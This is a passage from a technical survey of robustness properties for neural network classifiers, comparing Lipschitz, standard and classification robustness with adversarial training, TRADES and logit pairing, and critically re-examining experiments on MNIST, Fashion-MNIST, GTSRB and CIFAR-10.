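In this network, the edge of the ball is a good place to look for an SR violation, because the output change reaches its maximum of 0.5 at −0.01 and is still 0.5 at −0.1. A full step to the left would find a violation with δ = 0.4, but none exists with δ = 1.

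In one dimension, a few random starts would solve the LR problem too, since a quarter of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 violates LR. They don't solve it for images, because they almost always lie near the edge of the ball. A random point in an L∞ ball has 784 independent pixel changes, and its L∞ distance from x̂ is the size of the largest change. The probability that all of them are smaller than ε/2 is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. The L2 distance from x̂ is almost always close to 16ε. To search the inner part of the ball, one has to choose the distance deliberately.

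The norm also affects how well the unclipped gradient pulls x′ inwards. The L2 distance pulls each pixel back in proportion to its change. At a corner of the cube, this pull is L/28 per pixel, and a pixel moves inwards if the slope of the output change with respect to that pixel is smaller. In L∞, the derivative of the distance is nonzero only for the pixel that has changed most. PGD pulls that pixel back while the others keep moving in whichever direction increases the output change, so the distance hardly shrinks. The LR code that Flinkow presents uses L2 for both distances.

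Another drawback of the unclipped difference is that its maximum is zero, at x̂, if LR already holds throughout the ball. A successful search then returns to the data point, where the two terms of the weight gradient cancel and the image contributes nothing to training. Without the cut-off, an LR constraint therefore stays active after it holds only if the objective is the quotient. For SR, by contrast, the unclipped search still finds the input with the largest output change.

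In the drone controller experiment, Flinkow and colleagues trained for LR with 50 PGD iterations and 80 random restarts. The input has only six numbers, and 42% of random samples violated LR for an ordinarily trained controller, so a clipped loss had many useful starting points. Before LR training, the attack found a violation around every data point. Training raised the share of points without a violation from 0% to 71.9% with DL2 and 93.8% with a fuzzy comparison. These results are weak evidence about LR searches on images, where random starts leave most distances unexplored.

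### Searching for steep pairs

Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, built a search around the quotient. For a data point x̂, it looks for the change r that maximises

‖f(x̂ + r) − f(x̂)‖ / ‖r‖

and then penalises the amount by which this exceeds the target constant. Earlier work had applied the same penalty to random pairs of points, but it succeeded only on toy datasets. Terjék suspected that random pairs come nowhere near the steepest slope.

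The usual alternative is to penalise the norm of the network's gradient at chosen points. This accounts for every direction around each point, whereas a pair measures only the change between its two points. But a pair can show a drop some distance away that the gradient misses. In network B, the gradient at x = −0.05 is zero, but the quotient between that point and x̂ is 10.

Terjék's search chooses a direction by power iteration, as in virtual adversarial training, but draws the distance at random, uniformly between 0.1 and 10 in L2 for CIFAR-10. This combination of direction and distance is optimal only if the quotient is the same at every distance, which Terjék grants is hardly ever true. On network B, if the search moves left by a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, half of the draws violate LR and a tenth find the steepest slope, while a search that always goes to the edge never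 finds a violation.

Virtual adversarial training is a special case of Lipschitz training if the target constant is zero, the output distance is a metric, and the inputs in the steepest pair are always ε apart. The quotient's denominator is then constant, so the search only has to maximize the output change. Miyato and colleagues' version doesn't match exactly because it uses KL divergence, which is not a metric. Network B doesn't meet the condition on input distance, because its quotient is 5 at the edge and 50 near x̂.

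Terjék tested the method on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second, the critic, compares them with real ones. In the variant used here, the critic must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On CIFAR-10, the pair search gave an average FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, of 12.96. Penalising the gradient norm gave 15.42 at best in the same implementation. On large images of faces, a gradient penalty did better, with 8.69 against 14.65 for the pair search, perhaps because the original program had been tuned for a gradient penalty.

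Even on CIFAR-10, the critic's gradient norm settled at about 5, so the penalty did not enforce the limit of 1. When a gradient penalty produced the same norm, the pair search found far more violations. A network can evidently have a low gradient norm where it is measured and still have outputs that change steeply between pairs of inputs elsewhere.

In a separate test, Terjék trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 4,000 labelled images. Accuracy was 82.5% with virtual adversarial training at a fixed radius of 8, and 83.5% with squared logit differences and a random radius between 1 and 10. Both the output distance and the choice of radius changed, so it isn't clear which change helped.

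A useful diagnostic in this work is the number of images in each batch that produce a violation. If nearly all do, the target constant is too strict or the penalty too weak. If almost none do, the penalty may be too strong, or the search may be missing violations.

These pairs always have one end at a data point (or a generated image). This suits LR as defined here, but a search for violations of the ordinary Lipschitz condition has to move both ends. Fischer and colleagues did this for their Lipschitz constraint, searching with each end near a different training image. If those images are far apart, the search measures an average slope over a long distance and can miss a short, steep drop.

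### Misleading gradients and step sizes

All these searches rely on the gradient pointing towards a violation, but training can stop it from doing so. Logit pairing methods, for example, penalise differences between the logits of two inputs, much as an SR loss does. Mosbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that these methods can make gradient-based attacks fail, so a network may look robust only because PGD misses violations.

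Suppose, for example, that z is 1 for |x| up to 0.08, then falls linearly to −1 at |x| = 0.1. The network misclassifies every input beyond 0.09, but a CR search that starts within 0.08 of x̂, a region covering 80% of the ball, has zero gradient and never moves. If z rose slightly with distance from x̂ before falling, PGD would even move back towards x̂, away from the misclassified inputs. An SR penalty at points within 0.08 would favour the flat shape, since the output there is constant. A verifier doesn't follow gradients, so it would still find the failure.

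Flinkow and colleagues cite Mosbach and colleagues' paper to warn that PGD depends heavily on the number of iterations and the step size, and often fails when these are badly chosen. On network B, PGD starting from the edge with steps of 0.025 visits −0.075, −0.05, −0.025 and 0. The largest LR violation among these points is 0.25. PGD misses the true maximum of 0.4 because its steps are longer than the drop is wide. With steps of 0.01 it would reach the maximum, but this would take nine iterations.

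In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues used AutoPGD, Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent (PGD). It adjusts the step size during the search according to how the loss responds, so the user chooses only the number of iterations and restarts. They ran 20 to 40 iterations with 3 to 70 restarts in training, and doubled the iterations in testing so that the attack was stronger than the one the network had trained against.

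In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues used 20 iterations and 30 restarts to search for worst-case inputs for standard robustness (SR) on MNIST, which can require up to 600 input gradients for each weight update. Virtual adversarial training with one power iteration needs only one, but it relies on a second-order approximation of the output divergence and always moves the full distance ε. AutoPGD can correct a badly chosen step size, but it can't help when the gradient is zero, because PGD then stays in place at any step size.

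## Which of these properties does standard adversarial training already cover?

Standard adversarial training searches for the input with the highest cross-entropy and then lowers the cross-entropy there. Its formula contains no δ, η or L, so one has to infer from the loss which property it trains for, and published accounts differ on this.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Casadio and colleagues assigned adversarial training to SR alone and data augmentation to CR alone. Their 2021 argument for SR was that training will never bring the loss of every perturbed input to zero, so we have to accept some maximum distance δ between the output and the label. This gives the property ‖f(x′) − y‖ ≤ δ, with the training loss as the measure of distance.

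In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues described adversarial training in both ways. In one passage, they say it searches for an input that violates SR and then trains the network to classify that input correctly. In another, they say it aims to give similar inputs the same class label but in effect improves SR, which they contrast with CR, the property most verification work studies. Their training objective uses the prediction loss at x′ with the true label and doesn't include f(x̂).

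Much of the confusion comes from the change in the definition of SR. Write p_c for the probability of the correct class at x′, and let y be 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The L∞ distance between the output and y is then 1 − p_c, because no other class can have a probability above 1 − p_c. Keeping this distance within δ means keeping p_c at or above 1 − δ, which is SCR with η = 1 − δ, apart from the strict inequality. Using cross-entropy as the distance also gives a lower limit on p_c. The 2021 argument was therefore sound, but the property it called SR was SCR. In 2022 Casadio and colleagues redefined SR by comparison with f(x̂) but left adversarial training in the SR column, which the old argument no longer supports.

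Their treatment of data augmentation is also hard to reconcile with this. Data augmentation and adversarial training both use cross-entropy to train on perturbed images with their original labels. One of their two augmentation methods even generated the extra images with an FGSM attack. If lowering the cross-entropy on such images trains for CR, it should still do so when a stronger attack generates them.

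### A limit on cross-entropy is a limit on probability

The cross-entropy at x′ is −log p_c, so for any number τ,

−log p_c ≤ τ exactly when p_c ≥ e^(−τ)

If the highest cross-entropy in the ball is τ, the network satisfies SCR on probabilities for every η below e^(−τ) and for none above it. The usual η of 0.52 corresponds to τ = 0.65, and η = 0.9 corresponds to τ = 0.105.

The two inner searches also have the same solution. DL2's loss for SCR on the log-probability is

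max(0, log η − log p_c) = max(0, cross-entropy − τ), where τ = −log η

Subtracting a constant doesn't change which input maximises a function, so an input that maximises cross-entropy also maximises DL2's loss. If the objective is η − p_c without a cut-off, its input gradient is p_c times the gradient of cross-entropy. Since p_c is positive, the two gradients have the same signs, and PGD under L∞ goes through the same points for both objectives from the same start. Cross-entropy also has none of the flat regions that the cut-off creates in DL2's loss, so adversarial training is, if anything, better at finding SCR violations.

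This applies only to SCR on probabilities. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin, so in the two-pixel network from the previous section, the cross-entropy search ends at the same point as the search for CR, not the search for SCR on logits.

The weight updates also match until p_c reaches η, where the DL2 loss stops producing updates but cross-entropy continues. The gradient of cross-entropy on the correct logit shrinks gradually, from −0.48 at a probability of 0.52 to −0.1 at 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.99. Adversarial training is thus SCR training without a fixed threshold. If it mixes clean and attacked images, as in the work of Goodfellow and colleagues, it also has the form of property-driven training, with a prediction loss at x̂ plus a constraint loss at x′.

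Some images can still fail when the average loss is low. As with the QLL loss, each violation of CR implies a minimum loss, here log 2, or about 0.69. If the true worst-case cross-entropy averages 0.1 over the data points, at most 14% of them can violate CR. For SCR with η = 0.9, the same calculation gives a limit of 95%, which is nearly useless.

### Cross-entropy as a smooth form of CR

Cross-entropy is also a loss for CR, since it equals the QLL loss for CR at p = 1. At other values of p, the QLL loss equals the cross-entropy computed on the logits multiplied by p, then divided by p. Flinkow and colleagues used p = 5 in their CR experiments, so these amount to adversarial training with sharpened probabilities, combined with ordinary training on clean images.

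A higher p brings the search closer to a CR search. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) works out the same scaling for attacks that aim at a chosen class. As the scale grows, the direction in which the attack pushes the logits becomes a "label flip", which raises the target class's logit and lowers that of the currently predicted class. For an attack without a target, the direction tends to one that raises the top rival's logit and lowers the correct class's, which is the CR search direction.

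At p = 1, with more than two classes, the two searches can disagree. Suppose there are three classes and the search has to choose between two inputs:

- At the first, one rival leads the correct class by 0.1 and the other is 10 behind. The network misclassifies this input, p_c is 0.475 and the cross-entropy is 0.74.
- At the second, both rivals are 0.5 behind. The network classifies this input correctly, p_c is 0.45 and the cross-entropy is 0.79.

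A search on cross-entropy selects the second input and misses the CR violation. For any η above 0.475, both inputs violate SCR, and the second does so by more.

Cross-entropy is also stricter than CR. The implications between SCR and CR mean that a network satisfies CR if its cross-entropy stays below log 2 throughout the ball, and violates CR if it reaches log m somewhere in the ball, where m is the number of classes. For ten digits, a network whose highest cross-entropy in the ball is between 0.69 and 2.30 may or may not satisfy CR. The margin is at least −log(e^τ − 1) when the cross-entropy is τ, so lowering the loss further raises the guaranteed margin, from 0.08 at τ = 0.65 to 2.2 at τ = 0.105.

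Adversarial training therefore covers CR and SCR on probabilities. It trains for SCR directly, and for CR through a smooth and somewhat stricter substitute.

In their 2026 experiments on CR, Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with other logics and with ordinary training, but their baseline did not include adversarial training. QLL at p = 1 gives the adversarial loss, so the large gap between QLL and ordinary training may be the familiar gap between adversarial and ordinary training. Only a comparison with standard adversarial training would show whether p = 5 adds anything. The value of p made little difference on their Fashion-MNIST constraint separating clothing from footwear. Networks trained with p = 1, 2, 5 and 10 had a constraint security between 98.9% and 99.4% under the QLL attack.

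### Falls in confidence, but not rises

The four small networks show how adversarial training ranks different kinds of behaviour. Their logits are (z, −z), and the highest cross-entropy in each ball is log(1 + exp(−2z)), evaluated at the lowest z in that ball.

| Network | Lowest z | Highest cross-entropy | Largest change in z | Largest change in z divided by change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: z = 1 + 50\|x\| | 1 | 0.13 | 5 | 50 |
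| B: a sudden drop from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 50 |
| A: z = 1 + 8x | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 8 |
| C: z = 0.1 + 2x | −0.1 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 2 |

Network D has the lowest loss even though its output changes most, while network C has the highest loss and its output changes least. In D, the search ends at x̂, where the factor of 50 has no effect on the output. The gradient for that factor is zero, so adversarial training does not change it.

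Adversarial training gives SR on probabilities some protection, because SCR implies a form of it. If p_c stays above η, no probability can change by as much as 1 − η. A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.05 therefore keeps every probability within 0.05 of its original value. The protection is weak where training can't bring the loss down that far. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their attack. For the other 54% of images, the correct class had a probability of 0.5 or less somewhere in the ball, so this argument can't guarantee an SR limit below 0.5 for those images.

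Adversarial training also penalises some networks that satisfy SR perfectly. For example, a network that assigns a probability of 10% to each of ten classes for every input never changes its output, but its cross-entropy loss is always 2.30.

Standard adversarial training gives no SR guarantee on logits. If z rises from 5 to 50, the logits change by 45, but the cross-entropy only falls from about 0.00005 to practically zero.

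### Why the loss sets no limit on steepness

Network B's output drops over a distance of 0.01. If the same drop took place over 0.0001, the highest cross-entropy would still be 0.31, but the slope would rise from 50 to 5,000. The loss at x′ depends on how low the output gets, not on the distance from x̂. LR is therefore the only one of the four properties with no direct counterpart in adversarial training.

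Adversarial training can still reduce slopes indirectly. Network A is z = b + wx, with b = 1 and w = 8. At the worst input, x′ = −0.1, the gradient of cross-entropy is −0.80 for b and +0.08 for w, so gradient descent raises the bias and lowers the slope. Adversarial training therefore changes both parameters, while ordinary training at x̂ = 0 changes only b, with a gradient of −0.24, and the SR loss changes only w.

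For a small ball around any image, a first-order approximation shows what it penalises:

highest cross-entropy ≈ cross-entropy at x̂ + ε · ‖Dᵀ(p − e_c)‖

Here D contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, p is the list of probabilities at x̂, and e_c has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For an L∞ ball, the norm is L1. With two classes, the second term is ε times (1 − p_c) times the slope of the gap between the two logits. Training therefore penalizes this slope, but the penalty shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class. For the same slope, the penalty at p_c = 0.99 is a fiftieth of the penalty at p_c = 0.5.

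Scaling up a network's output can also lower the loss while increasing the slope. Multiplying network A's output by 10 gives z = 10 + 80x. This changes neither its predictions nor the distance to the nearest misclassified input, but the highest cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.02 and the slope rises from 8 to 80. So adversarial training favours a large margin relative to the slope, not a small slope as such.

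The same scaling hurts a network that misclassifies some point in the ball. For network C, it would raise the highest cross-entropy in the ball from 0.80 to 2.13. On a difficult dataset, where attacks still succeed on many images, training may therefore keep the logits small, and small logits tend to have small slopes.

### TRADES and adversarial logit pairing

Two well-known variants do penalise the distance between the outputs at x̂ and x′. The first is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In its usual form, it minimises the average over data points of

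L(f(x̂), y) + β · max { KL(p(x̂) ‖ p(x′)) : x′ in the ε-ball }

The label appears only in the first term, which is cross-entropy on the clean image. The second term is the largest KL divergence between the network's probabilities at x̂ and at x′. This second term is an SR loss without a cut-off, and virtual adversarial training approximates it with power iteration.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed the second variant in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). It minimises the average of

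L_adv + λ · ‖f(x̂) − f(x′)‖²

where L_adv is the cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and attacked images, f gives the logits, and the norm is L2. PGD finds x′ by maximising cross-entropy, as in standard adversarial training.

The 7-or-9 example shows how the penalties differ. The table assumes two classes, 7 and 9, with 7 correct and logits of the form (z, −z). Each row takes x′ as given.

| Probability of 7, at x̂ and at x′ | Cross-entropy at x′ | KL divergence | Squared logit distance |
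|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 83% | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 85% and 45% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.87 |
| 51% and 91% | 0.09 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Cross-entropy is lowest for the jump from 51% to 91%, which Casadio and colleagues consider a failure. It is nearly as high for the harmless-looking step from 51% to 49% as for the drop from 85% to 45%. The other two penalties match their judgment in all four cases. TRADES is much closer to SR than standard adversarial training is.

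Logit pairing is a weaker match than the table suggests because it finds its training inputs with an attack on cross-entropy. That attack searches for inputs that lower confidence in the 7, so it will seldom return one that raises confidence to 91%. The penalty is the same for rises and falls, but training applies it mostly to falls. TRADES searches with the same KL divergence that it penalises, so it can find both rises and falls. Logit pairing also has the weakness, described earlier, that it can mislead gradient-based attacks.

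If the KL divergence is at most κ throughout the ball, then by Pinsker's inequality no probability changes by more than √(κ/2), which guarantees SR with δ = √(κ/2). For example, κ = 0.02 gives δ = 0.1. Neither variant divides by the distance between x̂ and x′, so neither trains directly for LR.

### The theory linking adversarial training to slopes

Despite its title, the main theorem of Roth and colleagues is about a loss of the SR kind. It covers training that adds λ · max ‖f(x̂) − f(x′)‖ to the prediction loss, with the distance measured on logits. The theorem also assumes that the whole ball lies in a region where the same ReLU units are active. The network is exactly linear there, so f(x′) − f(x̂) = D(x′ − x̂), and the largest output change is

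ε · ‖D‖

where ‖D‖ is the operator norm, the most by which D can stretch an input change. Penalising the largest output change is then the same as penalising ε‖D‖. In such a region, ‖D‖ is also the smallest L for which LR holds, so SR with δ = εL and LR with L become the same property.

The theorem shows that the searches also match. As the step size of PGD goes to infinity, the latest gradient alone determines each new position, which lies on the edge of the ball in the direction of that gradient. With L2 distances for inputs and outputs, this is power iteration, which searches for the direction that D stretches most. For some other pairs of norms, such as L∞ for inputs and L2 for outputs, computing the operator norm is NP-hard even though the network is linear.

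None of this carries over exactly to cross-entropy. Roth and colleagues show in their appendix that an attack on cross-entropy pushes the logits in the direction p − e_c, which depends on the label and the current probabilities, whereas the direction of greatest stretch depends only on D. In the two-pixel network, with an L2 ball of radius 0.1, the largest possible output change is 0.79, but the worst input for cross-entropy changes the output by only 0.53. Training on that input would penalize the slope in one direction and might leave a steeper slope in another direction unchanged.

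Small slopes don't have to conflict with accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some function with a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r classifies every point in every ball of radius r correctly. For two classes one can take

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative point − distance to the nearest positive point) / 2r

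and predict "positive" when f is above zero. Each distance changes by no more than the input does, so f changes by at most 1/r times the input change. At a positive point, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1 and stays positive at every distance below r. The theorem says that such a function exists, not that adversarial training will find it. Multiplying f by 100 gives the same classifier with a slope 100 times as large, and cross-entropy would prefer it.

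### What measurements of slopes have found

Roth and colleagues tested the connection on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. They compared four kinds of training:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with PGD
- a global penalty on the operator norm of each layer's weights
- a local penalty on the largest singular value of the network's derivative matrix at each training image, which is its operator norm in L2

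They set the penalty strengths so that accuracy on clean images matched that of the adversarially trained network. They then computed all the singular values of the derivative matrix for 200 random test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training and the local penalty both reduced the singular values considerably, whereas the global penalty had almost no effect on them.

Accuracy under attack followed the same pattern. The local penalty matched adversarial training in both the small network and the much larger WRN-28-10, while the global penalty helped little. This is stronger evidence than the singular values alone, because it shows that reducing local slopes directly has nearly the same effect as training on attacked images. The attacks used only ten steps, but Roth and colleagues report that more steps didn't change their conclusions.

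The theorem's assumption about ReLU units was less restrictive than it looks, because the adversarially trained network stayed close to linear around test images up to roughly the radius used in training, even in the direction of an attack. Its largest singular value also stayed low as distance from the image increased, while the ordinary network's grew quickly. Around random inputs far from the data, adversarial training left the size of the linear regions unchanged. The effect of adversarial training is therefore local, and a Lipschitz bound over all inputs may remain large.

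These singular values are for the last hidden layer, before the final weight matrix turns its outputs into logits. A large final matrix could restore some of the lost slope, so they don't directly measure L in LR. They also describe the slope only at single points, and Terjék's experiments showed that a network can have low gradients at the points measured but still change steeply between pairs of points.

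*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) used 20 steps of PGD to maximise the ratio of output change to input change between pairs of inputs, with each pixel moving by up to 8/255. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all the adversarial training methods gave smaller estimated Lipschitz constants than ordinary training. LR uses the same ratio, so these estimates are closer to the property than singular values are. But PGD can miss short, steep drops, so the true constants may be larger.

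Neither experiment divides the slope by the margin. Halving all the logits would halve every slope on the logits without making the network harder to attack, so some of the measured reduction under adversarial training may come from smaller outputs. The equal robustness under the local penalty suggests that smaller outputs aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much they contribute.

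Even if adversarial training gives a network a smaller slope than ordinary training does, that slope may still be far above the chosen L. In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, none of the training methods tested, including adversarial training, protected networks against attacks on Lipschitz robustness with L = 10.

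## What happens when a network trained for one property is tested on another?

Training networks that differ only in the target property, then testing each on every property, would directly check the predictions drawn from the loss functions in the previous sections. Casadio and colleagues ran a similar experiment, and the network they trained for LR did best on both SR and CR. However, their networks also differed in several other ways that could have produced this result.

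### How the networks were trained

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST and part of GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. The GTSRB part had ten classes, with 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images. These were cropped and converted to greyscale, and each measured 48 by 48 pixels. Each network had a hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and an output layer with one score per class, limited to the range −100 to 100. All networks trained for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

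Besides ordinary training, Casadio and colleagues tried these methods, all with ε = 0.1:

- Data augmentation, which added two altered copies of each image, either random or made with FGSM.
- Adversarial training, which used PGD and computed cross-entropy only on the attacked images.
- Constraint training with α = 1 and β = 0.2, for SR with δ = 10, LR with L = 10, or SCR with η = 0.52.
- A control with the same weights and the same PGD sampling, but with cross-entropy as the constraint loss.

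### Proofs

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, the later version of this work, used Marabou to check the properties around 200 test images. The networks for this test had only 30 neurons, to keep verification feasible.

On Fashion-MNIST, SR held for 0.5% of images after ordinary training, 65.8% after SR training and 100% after LR training. (65.8% of 200 images is not a whole number, so that figure probably leaves out some images.) CR held for 34% of images after LR training and 2% after SCR training. LR held for no images, even after LR training.

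LR training thus did better than SR training on SR, and better than SCR training on CR. Casadio and colleagues had predicted the first result, because LR implies SR. But that implication applies only to images around which LR holds, and here LR failed around all of them, so the LR-trained network must have met SR some other way. It may, for example, satisfy LR with L = 100, which a pass-or-fail test at L = 10 can't detect but which is enough to guarantee SR with δ = 10 at this radius.

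### Attacks and accuracy

The 2021 version of the experiment used PGD to attack the 100-unit networks at a range of radii. The LR-trained network had higher constraint security than the SR-trained one against both SR and LR attacks, reaching 100% against SR attacks. Both networks did worst against LR attacks. Neither SCR training nor SR training protected against attacks on the other property. Casadio and colleagues concluded that when neither of two properties implies the other, training for one protects only against attacks on that one.

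The attack may have been too weak to support this. The paper's description suggests that the same PGD search supplied the input for every property, and that the property only determined whether that input counted as a violation. If the search maximised cross-entropy, it could miss rises in confidence and violations close to x̂. The SR and LR figures would then be too high, by amounts that could differ between networks.

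Random sampling was no help in telling the networks apart. It gave a constraint accuracy of 100% for SR and over 98% for SCR.

The paper also reports accuracy on clean test images:

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Augmentation, random | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation, FGSM | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Constraint: cross-entropy | 87.6% | 92.4% |
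| Constraint: SR | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Constraint: SCR | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Constraint: LR | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Only adversarial training lowered accuracy much, by 8.9 percentage points on GTSRB and 3.1 on Fashion-MNIST compared with ordinary training. The 11-point drop that Casadio and colleagues report is the gap between adversarial training and FGSM augmentation on GTSRB.

### Data augmentation against constraint training

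Under SR attacks, adversarial training did best, with SR constraint training close behind. The cross-entropy control generally did worse than SR training. Both kinds of data augmentation did worse than ordinary training, which surprised Casadio and colleagues. They report the same trends under LR and SCR attacks.

The network's size was part of the reason. When the comparison was repeated with an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation did better than ordinary training but still worse than every other method.

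The amount of training may also have contributed. Adding two copies of each image tripled the dataset, so the augmented networks had three times as many weight updates in 100 epochs. Long training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge the logits, which makes SR harder to satisfy even if the network's predictions are no easier to flip. Larger logits can't explain the similar trend under SCR attacks, since enlarging them doesn't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

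The cross-entropy control and adversarial training both apply cross-entropy to attacked images, and they differ mainly in how heavily they weight those images. The control gives attacked images a weight of 0.2 and clean images a weight of 1, while adversarial training uses attacked images alone. On GTSRB, the control kept accuracy at 92.4%, but adversarial training fell to 83.5%. Much of the difference between "adversarial training" and "constraint training" in this experiment could therefore come from the weighting rather than the property each one targets.

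### A tighter limit for LR than for SR

The LR limit in this experiment was at least ten times as strict as the SR limit. SR training stops reducing the output change once it falls to 10, while LR training continues to reduce it towards 1 or below. The LR-trained network therefore has a tenfold safety margin when both networks are tested at δ = 10. A network that only just meets a limit on its training images will miss it on some test images, and this alone could explain why the SR-trained network scored 65.8% and the LR-trained network 100%.

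The same difference affects CR. By the margin condition for L∞ output distance, an output change of up to 10 is guaranteed not to alter the prediction only if the margin at x̂ is above 20, or odds of about 485 million to one between the top two classes. If the change is at most 1, a margin of 2 is enough, or odds of about 7 to one. SR training with δ = 10 therefore gives the prediction almost no protection.

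Training a network for SR with δ = 1 would have separated the two explanations. If that network also reached about 100% on SR and 34% on CR, the tighter limit would account for the whole advantage of LR training. If it scored lower, the rest of the advantage would have to come from LR training's stricter treatment of points near x̂ or from the different inputs its search finds.

### How output size affects the results

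SR and LR both depend on the scale of the scores, and here the scores were not probabilities. If an ordinarily trained network's scores stay between −100 and 100, dividing the weights and biases of its last layer by 20 puts them all between −5 and 5. No score can then change by more than 10, so SR with δ = 10 holds around every image in the L∞ norm. The network still makes the same predictions and is just as easy to fool.

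This rescaled network reaches the same 100% as the LR-trained one without any robustness training. The SR result is therefore weak evidence that LR training made the network more robust in any useful sense, because the training may only have shrunk the scores.

CR does not have this problem because it depends only on which score is largest. Going from 2% to 34% requires the margins to grow relative to how far the scores move, so the CR figure is the most informative result in the comparison. The increase is from 4 to 68 of the 200 test images, so the choice of images can't explain it either.

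Variation between training runs might explain the 2021 paper's result, but the paper gives no spread across runs. When Flinkow and colleagues trained five small MNIST networks for CR with QLL in 2026, the share of images with a proof averaged 46.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points. Their dataset and method differed from those in the 2021 paper, but networks of this kind can evidently differ a great deal by chance.

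### Which definitions did the training use?

According to the 2021 paper, training used the constraints as defined there, which compare f(x′) with the label y. With raw scores, this changes what SR and LR require. If y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, SR with δ = 10 requires the correct class's score to lie between −9 and 11 and every other score between −10 and 10. A network that gives any class a score of 15 at the unperturbed input x̂ therefore violates SR there.

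LR becomes stricter still. Even at the edge of the ball, every score has to be within 1 of its label, so a network with constant scores of 8 and −8 would fail everywhere. This strictness would explain why LR attacks were the hardest to resist. Training on this loss resembles fitting the scores to ones and zeros, so it keeps them small and rewards correct predictions. Both effects would help the LR-trained network, and neither has much to do with limiting its slope.

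The code may not have matched the text. SR held for 100% of random samples, which would be surprising if any score much beyond 10 counted as a failure. The proofs in the later version use the revised definitions, which concern output changes. If its networks were still trained on the label-based definition, training for LR gave an extra reward for accuracy.

SCR raises a similar question because these networks had no softmax layer. Read literally, the SCR constraint required the correct class to score at least 0.52 on a scale from −100 to 100. SCR doesn't imply CR on raw scores, so a CR figure of 2% would not be surprising.

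If the code applied softmax before checking the threshold, as Fischer and colleagues did in DL2, then SCR does imply CR. In that case, SCR held in the neighbourhoods of at most 2% of images, so training failed to achieve its own target. The printed cross-entropy formula takes the logarithm of the network's outputs, which is undefined for negative scores, so the code must have included a step that the text omits.

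### The Lipschitz constraints in DL2

An earlier result also seems to show that Lipschitz training works very well. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, note that among DL2's constraints on pairs of training images, only the Lipschitz constraint improved greatly with training, from 5.62% to 99.78% on Fashion-MNIST. They left this constraint out of their own comparison because it uses neither "and" nor "if … then", the two connectives they wanted to study.

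Fischer and colleagues tested two Lipschitz constraints. The first requires the logits of two random training images to differ by less than L times the distance between the images, with L = 1. The second requires the same after each pixel in both images is changed by any amount up to 0.3, provided the images remain valid. Here they set L to 0.1 on MNIST, 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. All distances are L2.

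| Constraint | Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DL2 | Constraint met, ordinary | Constraint met, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between training images | MNIST | 99.54% | 97.90% | 9.65% | 99.90% |
| Between training images | Fashion-MNIST | 92.66% | 89.08% | 5.62% | 99.78% |
| Between training images | CIFAR-10 | 91.39% | 90.57% | 5.00% | 99.41% |
| Between their neighbourhoods | MNIST | 99.62% | 99.56% | 0% | 100% |
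| Between their neighbourhoods | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79% | 81.10% | 0% | 98.64% |
| Between their neighbourhoods | CIFAR-10 | 92.11% | 92.05% | 0% | 99.55% |

Unlike LR, the first constraint involves no ε-ball and no search. It limits the average slope between two images that are usually far apart, but doesn't restrict how the output changes between them. Suppose two images are 10 apart and a two-class network gives logits of (3, −3) for one and (−3, 3) for the other. The logits differ by about 8.5, so the constraint holds. The whole change could still happen within 0.001 of the first image, where LR would fail by a huge factor. The figure of 99.78% therefore doesn't measure robustness to small perturbations.

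The second constraint does use a search, but it has the same weakness. If a pixel is black in one image and white in the other, the two points differ by at least 0.4 in that pixel no matter how the search moves them.

Output size matters here too, since a network can satisfy either constraint by shrinking its logits. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training for the second constraint raised satisfaction from 0% to nearly 100% while accuracy fell by only 0.06 points. This would be expected if the network had mainly learned to produce smaller logits. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 11.7 points, so something else happened there, perhaps because images of shirts, coats and pullovers look alike and lie closer together.

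For each network, Fischer and colleagues reported results from whichever of the last 25 epochs had the highest product of accuracy and constraint satisfaction, which makes the figures look somewhat better than those of a typical run. They also tested each network only on the constraint it was trained for, so the experiment can't show whether Lipschitz training protects the predicted class.

### Lipschitz training tested on classification

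Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) tested this in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They split the classifier into an embedding network, which turns an image into a short list of numbers (16 for MNIST), and a final classifier that works on those numbers. The argument for the certified radius still applies, with distance to the class boundary replacing the margin. If the boundary is more than r away from the embedded image and the embedding has a Lipschitz bound of L, no input change smaller than r/L can alter the class.

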